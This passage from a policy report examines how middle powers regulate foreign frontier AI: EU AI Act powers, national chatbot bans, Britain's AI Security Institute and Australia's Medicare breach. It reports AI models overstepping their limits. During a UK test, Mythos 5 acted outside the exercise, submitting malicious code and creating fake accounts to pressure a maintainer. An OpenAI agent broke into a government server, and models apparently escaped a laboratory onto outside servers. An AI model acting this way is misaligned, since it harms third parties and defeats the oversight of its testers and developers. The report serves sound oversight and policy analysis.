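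OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the exemption still holds because they never meant to test in the real world. The Commission could reply that Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider had a duty to assess and reduce its risks. For an unreleased model, the Commission would be asking a court to read the exemption narrowly.

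If the Commission took a widely used model off the market, it would cut off European hospitals and ministries along with everyone else, much as the American order did in June. India's central bank avoided this problem by barring card networks from adding new customers while letting existing cards keep working. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale as well as end it, so the Commission may be able to bar new customers in the same way.

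### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the digital omnibus, because consultations had revealed "implementation challenges". The amendments, now law, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some organisations that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, a duty that now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

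The omnibus did not change the powers over model developers in Articles 92, 93 and 101. The Commission's online edition of the Act, updated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the omnibus amended, and none are in those articles. The omnibus may have given a bank that screens applicants with Claude sixteen more months to comply, but it gave Anthropic no such delay.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos

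In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test the model but could not compel Anthropic to allow it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that thirty members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to secure access, and that a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of the short notice. In the same period, Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access if needed once the AI Office had its powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

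By 1 June Anthropic had decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. The American order shut down Mythos 5 before ENISA had used it. CEPS complained at the time that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory, and that Washington could close even that route overnight.

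On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

As far as outsiders can tell, the access was voluntary. The Next Web treats it as an early example of the Act at work and attributes the power to Article 55, but that article lists the developer's own duties. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access, and the Commission has not announced using it. The threat of its use may still have helped, because the power had been in force for more than five weeks when the access came through. But ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. The same law applied to both companies, so the difference in speed probably had more to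 do with the companies than with the Act.

Voluntary access also left gaps. Neither side said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had received, and safeguards can change the results of a hacking test. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). To get access to the newer model, ENISA would have to negotiate again or the Commission would have to use Article 92.

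Chinese open-weight models involve no such negotiation. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are testing several of them alongside American and European systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The two bodies can download the weights without permission, but the Commission could not effectively recall a model they found to be faulty.

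### Twenty middle powers compared

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far of what middle powers require of general-purpose models. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions and recorded each relevant provision separately. If a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Local experts helped check the results, which are current as of 30 July.

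The provisions fall into four areas that cover a model from development to use: assessing systemic risks, evaluating the model, prohibiting and detecting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. Eleven have provisions in all four, but only five of those have more than one in each.

Only 22 percent of the provisions in these texts are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models. Binding duties usually fall on the bank, online platform or public buyer that uses a model, and existing regulators enforce them. About four in five of the responsible bodies had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue.

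The percentages count every provision equally, although one article of the AI Act backed by a fine can matter more than fifty paragraphs of guidance. The share of binding provisions also falls when a regulator splits its guidance into many short provisions, even though no duty changes. The finding about evaluation does not depend on counting provisions, and it matters more for control over foreign models.

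In the mapping, prohibitions also address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The paper's example is sexual imagery of children. Developers largely determine whether a model can produce it when they choose the training data and tune the model for safety. A law that punishes people for making or sharing such images is necessary, but it takes effect only after the harm and does not change the model.

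### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has the closest national equivalent to the European rules. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative. Developers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

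| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the extra duties | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further conditions |
| Main safety duty | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Assess and reduce risks |
| Regulator's access | Documents, API and source code | Documents and investigations |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

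Korea's duty to assess risk is binding, but it is less specific than a duty to test the model, which Schwab and colleagues count separately. The fine is tiny for a company like OpenAI, and the ministry can impose it only if a developer disobeys an order to correct its failure to assess risk. The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted.

The Act still has some use despite its low fine of $20,000. The ministry can order a company to stop a violation, and a developer that wants Korean government contracts or Korean partners has other reasons to comply. But a foreign developer that ignored the ministry would lose very little money.

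### Whether Europe's rules spread

The EU has often set standards for the rest of the world without any treaty, a pattern scholars call the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet strict European rules may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two systems. If this happened with AI, countries such as Chile or Kenya would benefit from European duties that they could not enforce on their own.

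Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views. Christoph argues that privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. He thinks AI is different because the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes. A developer can give its European customers full documentation and other customers only what their own laws require. He makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules might force changes to the model itself if regulators specify them early enough.

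Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The code would then become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Both arguments work for some of the duties. The table applies them to each in turn.

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents and training summary | Yes, by handing them over only where the law requires it |
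| Authorised representative | Yes |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, account by account |
| Testing before release | Hardly, because the results concern the same model everywhere |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Only by training and maintaining a second version |
| Security of the weights | No, because a thief can use a copy stolen anywhere |

Iradukunda's argument is weakest on filters. Anthropic already varies the safeguards between Fable and Mythos, and it could do the same by country. But the filter it added to Fable 5 in June applied to users everywhere, although only the US government had demanded a fix. A single version is simpler to maintain, and the company may also have thought the filter worth having.

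Christoph underestimates the effect of testing outside Europe. Once Anthropic has paid to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a fix in the weights protects users in both Paris and Nairobi. But users in Nairobi benefit only while the fix stays in place, and Kenya has no right to see the test results. A developer can also avoid European duties by not selling a model in Europe, in which case the duties might have no effect on that model anywhere.

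### Leicht's objection

Leicht doubts that this kind of regulation can work. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. European technology rules used to spread while few politicians in Washington paid attention, but the US government now regards American AI as a strategic asset and increasingly treats European rules as a trade dispute. Leicht would have middle powers concentrate on how people use models within their own borders.

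The record since August supports only part of this. The EU did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but its powers over developers took effect on the date set in the Act, and the omnibus did not weaken them. The first requests followed three weeks later, and OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to theirs. None of this has yet burdened developers much, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the Commission tried to fine an American company €600 million.

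American politics may also become less hostile. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI, and the Commission hopes this will make a global agreement easier. But the new Congress might not stop the president from answering a European fine with tariffs.

Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht mainly by showing what his approach leaves out. Most middle powers already do roughly what he recommends, since their binding rules apply to organisations that use AI. Those rules cannot address dangerous abilities that a developer creates in training and that no single application reveals. Schwab and colleagues also argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to prohibit. Chile, for example, could give its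 regulators a right to see the test results that developers already produce for Brussels. This would cost a developer almost nothing, so it would carry much less political risk than a fine.

In the EU's case, the investigations that Bloomberg expects would test Leicht's view better than anything so far. The Commission would have to decide whether to demand access to the models, and the Court of Justice would probably end up ruling on any fine and on whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a laboratory.

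## Bans on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the whole EU market but has not yet done so. Since 2023, individual countries have used the simpler power of blocking a chatbot within their own borders. Most of them got changes within weeks, but mainly to notices, forms and filters rather than to the model itself. DeepSeek told Italy that European law did not apply to the company.

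| Country and service | Start | Access restored | Where the changes applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 (about 4 weeks) | Mostly Europe, some worldwide |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | The order has no end date | Italy, after a separate consumer case |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 (72 days) | South Korea |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 (22 days) | Partly worldwide |
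| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 (12 days) | Partly worldwide |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed paying customers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry and soon had wider concerns. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets them out: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data for training, had no clear legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also produced false statements about real people.

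The Garante's president issued an emergency order on 30 March under Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Article 58 lets a regulator limit a company's use of personal data. The order applied to OpenAI, not to Italy's internet providers. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that it required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users itself.

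Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands the Garante made after a video meeting with OpenAI. OpenAI had to meet seven of them before ChatGPT could return. They included an explanation of how it used personal data in training, forms for objecting to that use, a way to correct or delete false information, and an age check.

Most of the Garante's seven demands were easy to meet, and OpenAI met them in under three weeks. Its age check relied on what users said about themselves and admitted teenagers of 13 and over who said a parent had agreed, although the Garante had asked for a check that excluded all minors. The demand for corrections concerned the model's behaviour most directly and achieved the least. It was harder to meet because a developer cannot find and edit a false statement in a model's weights as it could in a database. The Garante accepted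 deletion where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching corrections and that people could send in requests.

The Garante had asked OpenAI to provide the forms "at least" to people connecting from Italy. OpenAI offered its objection form throughout Europe, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to users elsewhere. Three days before ChatGPT returned, OpenAI introduced a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training. This setting may not have resulted from the ban. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said it came from months of earlier work.

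The Garante's last two demands, for stronger age verification and a public information campaign, were due after the reopening, when it had less leverage. OpenAI chose an age-verification company by the end of September. For the campaign, it bought newspaper space and gave an interview without first agreeing on the content with the Garante, which objected strongly. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the campaign properly.

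A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so any national regulator there could act against it. In February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base and became the lead authority. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish regulator, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine had taken nineteen months to impose, while the ban had produced results in four weeks.

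The ruling makes it harder for Italy to repeat its 2023 ban on ChatGPT. A national regulator can still take urgent measures against a company based in another EU country, but only on its own territory and for at most three months.

### DeepSeek's two answers

In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek how they used Italians' data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and blocked the service the same day (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The lawyer D'Ottavio points out in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* that this time the order was definitive, not temporary.

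Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek app was no longer in Italian app stores, but that people who had already registered could still use the service. OpenAI itself carried out Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, but a regulator cannot count on a company to do this if the company rejects its authority.

South Korea got further with DeepSeek. Investigators there had detected the app contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February. IAPP calls the withdrawal voluntary, and Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance*, calls it self-imposed, though some news reports say the regulator halted the downloads.

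In April the Korean regulator told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred. By then DeepSeek had added age checks and fixed several security weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April with a Korean-language privacy policy that referred to Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. Korean users could now refuse to have their data sent to China and the United States. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek accepted the recommendations in part.

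The complaints in Italy and South Korea were similar, and the fixes would have cost about the same, so the outcomes differed mainly because DeepSeek was willing to deal with the South Korean regulator but not the Italian one. The South Korean regulator let DeepSeek withdraw the app voluntarily and gave it a list of things to fix. Accepting European law also carried more risk, because DeepSeek had no European base and admitting that the GDPR applied in Italy could have exposed it to regulators in some thirty countries.

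DeepSeek did, however, cooperate with Italy's consumer authority, AGCM, which opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not properly warn users that it could give false answers. AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026)). DeepSeek put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and agreed to invest in reducing false answers, though AGCM (2026) accepted that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. AGCM got these commitments without blocking anything, but its main demand required DeepSeek to add only a few lines of text.

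### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, sent notices to X, the social network that hosts Grok, on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January (Yusof 2026, *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok*). The existing safeguards relied largely on users reporting pictures after Grok had made them, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

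A 2020 Indonesian regulation lets the communications ministry block online services that carry prohibited content. Malaysia's communications act makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive material, and the country's regulator, MCMC, used almost those words in the statement DW quotes. MCMC demanded effective safeguards before it would restore access, and appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings.

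Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after X's representatives met officials and gave assurances about safeguards. Indonesia waited for a written commitment, in which X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that an Indonesian official called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

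X was under pressure from larger regulators at the same time. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

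The change for all users came four days after the first block and two days after Ofcom acted. The dates don't show which mattered more, but the threat of a British fine was probably the stronger reason to change the product worldwide. Indonesia and Malaysia added to the pressure by acting first, and they got commitments directly from the company. Their officials could easily check the result by asking Grok for a prohibited picture.

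### Ways around a block

A company usually blocks a country by refusing connections from internet addresses there. A VPN (virtual private network) gets around this by routing the connection through a computer in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found that searches for VPNs rose after the ChatGPT ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Neither measure shows how many people kept using ChatGPT.

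Users may also reach the same model through another company's product. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. Other products, such as the app NOVA AI, offer several chatbots through one interface. A ban that names only ChatGPT or DeepSeek does not cover these products, so a regulator would have to identify the companies that resell the model and act against them too.

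Blocking a service does not stop people from running downloaded weights, including DeepSeek's. This hardly matters to the Garante, which objected to how DeepSeek handled Italians' data, because a copy on an Italian company's own server sends no data to DeepSeek. But it would matter a great deal in a case like Grok's, since someone with a downloadable image model can make the same abusive pictures at home. There would be no service to block, though the police could still pursue that person.

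### What the ChatGPT ban cost Italy

Two studies of programmers on GitHub, the website where developers share code, reached different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy's ban and four after it began. Experienced Italian developers did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems, but their overall output did not clearly change. Less experienced Italian developers were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing the less experienced developers down.

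*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it ended. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Because it covers a longer period, it is the better guide to the effects of a lasting ban. But it measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, so it is less clear how much useful software Italy lost.

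A working paper from 2023 put the cost to business much higher. Shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI did 8.7 percent worse than similar European shares during the ban, according to *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023). That seems far too large an effect for the brief loss of a four-month-old chatbot, especially as people could get around the ban. The published article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), emphasises a narrower and more convincing comparison between analysts who covered the same company. Those in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than those abroad.

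These costs date from a time when few companies depended on ChatGPT. A company that has since built its programming or customer service around one model would lose more from a ban, and its foreign competitors would still have the model. A government that threatens a ban today therefore has to consider how long its own businesses and ministries could manage without the model.

### When a ban gives a state leverage

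In each successful ban, the regulator could name a specific fault, and the company could fix it easily and wanted to stay in the market. When Italy imposed its second ban, the company it targeted did not want to stay, at least at first. If the regulator had demanded that ChatGPT never say anything false about an Italian, OpenAI would not have known how to comply.

A regulator also learns little about how a model works by banning it. OpenAI gave the Garante a fuller description of its training data in May 2023, three weeks after ChatGPT returned, in answer to an information request that the Garante could have sent without a ban. By OpenAI's own account, the data came from the public internet, licensed sources, users and paid trainers. The Korean investigators could observe the DeepSeek app's connections themselves, but not what the model had learned.

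A ban also cannot force a company to stay, since a company that leaves has complied. The threat of a ban is weak in a small market, where leaving may cost a developer less than even a modest fix. A state with a larger market can wait longer for a company to respond if it blocks only new customers, as India did with the card networks and South Korea did with DeepSeek.

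## Testing and incident reports by consent: Britain and Australia

American developers let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, so, unlike a regulator that bans a chatbot, it can examine the models themselves. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute. That same month, the Australian government learned from an OpenAI email that one of the company's agents had broken into a government website in June.

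### What the institute does with early access

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023. A minister told the House of Lords that by November 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks, and with the government's defence laboratory.

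Early access lets the institute measure what a model can do before attackers can use it. For example, Anthropic included the institute's tests on simulated networks in its safety report on Claude Opus 5, alongside five cyber evaluations of its own. The report found that Opus 5 had improved at finding software flaws but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A British agency could conclude that Opus 5 is worth trying on its own code and that Mythos 5's release was more alarming.

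These tests carry risks. In July 2026 the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and, as usual, left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm. It has since ended routine internet access and improved its monitoring.

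The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, developers and governments agreed on the principle of testing, and in 2025 Britain signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. No British statute requires a developer to submit a model, allow time for tests or act on the results.

### The White House request

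Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

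The company did let some outsiders test Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had API access for ten business days (METR 2026). But METR tested how well the model could do AI research, so its work could not replace British tests of the model's hacking skills. The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week, even though OpenAI rates that model's cyber capability as "critical".

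The *Financial Times* reported that officials in Whitehall and at the institute were concerned about Anthropic's decision (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Publicly, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it was entitled to go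 first "because they're American companies". The official added that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument is partly convincing. Whoever gets a capable hacking model first has time to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar, which is also why Britain values early access. But the argument doesn't explain why British testers couldn't work alongside American ones, unless officials feared a leak. The claim about a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

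It is unclear when the White House first made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials made it weeks before Politico found out. The request may also have affected models that anyone could buy. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted.

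### How access returned

Britain responded mainly through private diplomacy. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, met Donald Trump at the United Nations two days before the story broke. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising that report, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

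Neither government has published the terms. The reports say that developers may share models with the institute before release, but not whether American testers still go first or how many days the British testers get. They also don't mention any promise of notice before another interruption. Access seems to have resumed in practice. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November safety report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on the British institute's tests.

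Britain did better this time than in June, when it failed to get its citizens and companies exempted from the American export order. The request was also smaller, because it concerned one government laboratory rather than a whole country's customers. But for about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, Britain had no public assurance that it would see the next Claude model in advance.

### Would a British law have helped?

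The government has not introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In August, after the institute disclosed its testing incident, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go.

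Members of Parliament have pushed for more. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a private member's bill that would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI. Ministers would also have to keep track of systems that might lead to it and limit them. Few private members' bills pass without government support. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a broader report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British policy. These include having no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system.

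A right of access like the European Commission's would help Britain most with models on general sale, such as Opus 5.5. Anthropic would have to weigh a White House request against a legal duty in a market it wants to keep. The right might not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. If the White House had issued a binding order instead of a request, a British statute would have forced Anthropic to disobey one government or the other.

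*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. The case for staying voluntary is that developers may tell a scientific partner more than they would tell an inspector who can fine them. That case weakened in September, when the companies' willingness to cooperate turned out to depend partly on Washington.

### The Medicare breach

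The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare statistics website. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

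OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Australian government had confirmed the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

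OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, but waited four weeks before writing to Services Australia. It sent the email at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

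| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

The Australian government therefore caused about a tenth of the delay. Its staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

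### Who had to report it

Australia's main breach-reporting laws require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. If OpenAI is right that its agent reached no personal information, that duty did not apply. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of critical systems to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Neither law appears to have required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agent had broken into someone else's system.

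Such laws work only if the victim knows about the attack. Services Australia could not have reported this one in June because it apparently did not know about it. Computer-crime law is an awkward substitute because its main offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI had asked the agent only to research medical spending.

The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline for developers would be an obvious provision, but it would have solved only part of the problem. If Australia had applied the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice, counting from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The breach would still have gone unreported for almost two months, so the law would also have to require developers to monitor their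 agents well enough to notice an intrusion. The government would also need a contact point that is staffed at night.

Britain's latest plan has a similar gap. Butcher, citing the *Telegraph*, reports that planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical national infrastructure report AI-related breaches. If an OpenAI agent broke into a British water company unnoticed, the duty to report would fall on the water company, which would not know about the breach.

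The US administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This could reveal incidents sooner, but an Australian agency would benefit only if OpenAI or the American government shared the information with it.

### What expertise buys without legal power

Britain had skilled testers and access to models but no right to it. Australia had jurisdiction over the harm, since the server belonged to its government, but depended on OpenAI to learn of it. Neither country could have solved its problem by copying the other. The British institute mainly tests models that developers are about to release, so it might never have seen the internal agent that entered the Medicare site. A law on incident reports would not have given British testers access to Mythos 5.1.

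Expertise is still worth paying for, because a government that can test models itself doesn't have to rely on developers' own figures when choosing between them. It can also keep testing if developers stop cooperating, by downloading open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and buying access to closed ones on general sale. But it would lose access before release and the option of testing with the safeguards off.

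That head start matters most to defenders. If the institute had ten business days with a new model, as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and found that it could break a common type of hospital software, the National Cyber Security Centre would have two weeks to warn hospitals. Without early access, the centre would start warning them on the day customers, including any attackers, got the model.

Developers also benefit from the arrangement. After the July incident, Anthropic studied the records of all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions, and on 23 October the company and the institute published separate analyses. Anthropic got evidence of a serious fault in its own model from a test it had not run. This gives the company a reason to keep sharing models, though evidently that reason did not outweigh the White House's wishes in September.

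### Pooled testing

Smaller countries could not easily build an institute like Britain's, and some are looking for ways to share the work. On 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers methods for testing and evaluating models, knowledge of what advanced systems can do, and cybersecurity work through both countries' national agencies. It creates no legal rights or obligations and does not mention giving Norwegian testers access to unreleased models, which developers would presumably have to approve.

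*Locked in*, a November paper from the British think tank IPPR, argues that Britain is unlikely to control any essential part of the AI industry alone. It says Britain should manage its dependence on American frontier models by working with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable.

One country could specialise in testing models' hacking skills and another in testing how well they work in its own languages, and each could rerun the other's surprising results. But if ten institutes all rely on voluntary access to the same American models, a single request from Washington could end that access for all of them. They would have a stronger claim to access if their governments also bought models together and made early testing a condition of the contract.

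## Procurement terms: the F-35 and the UAE's AI campus

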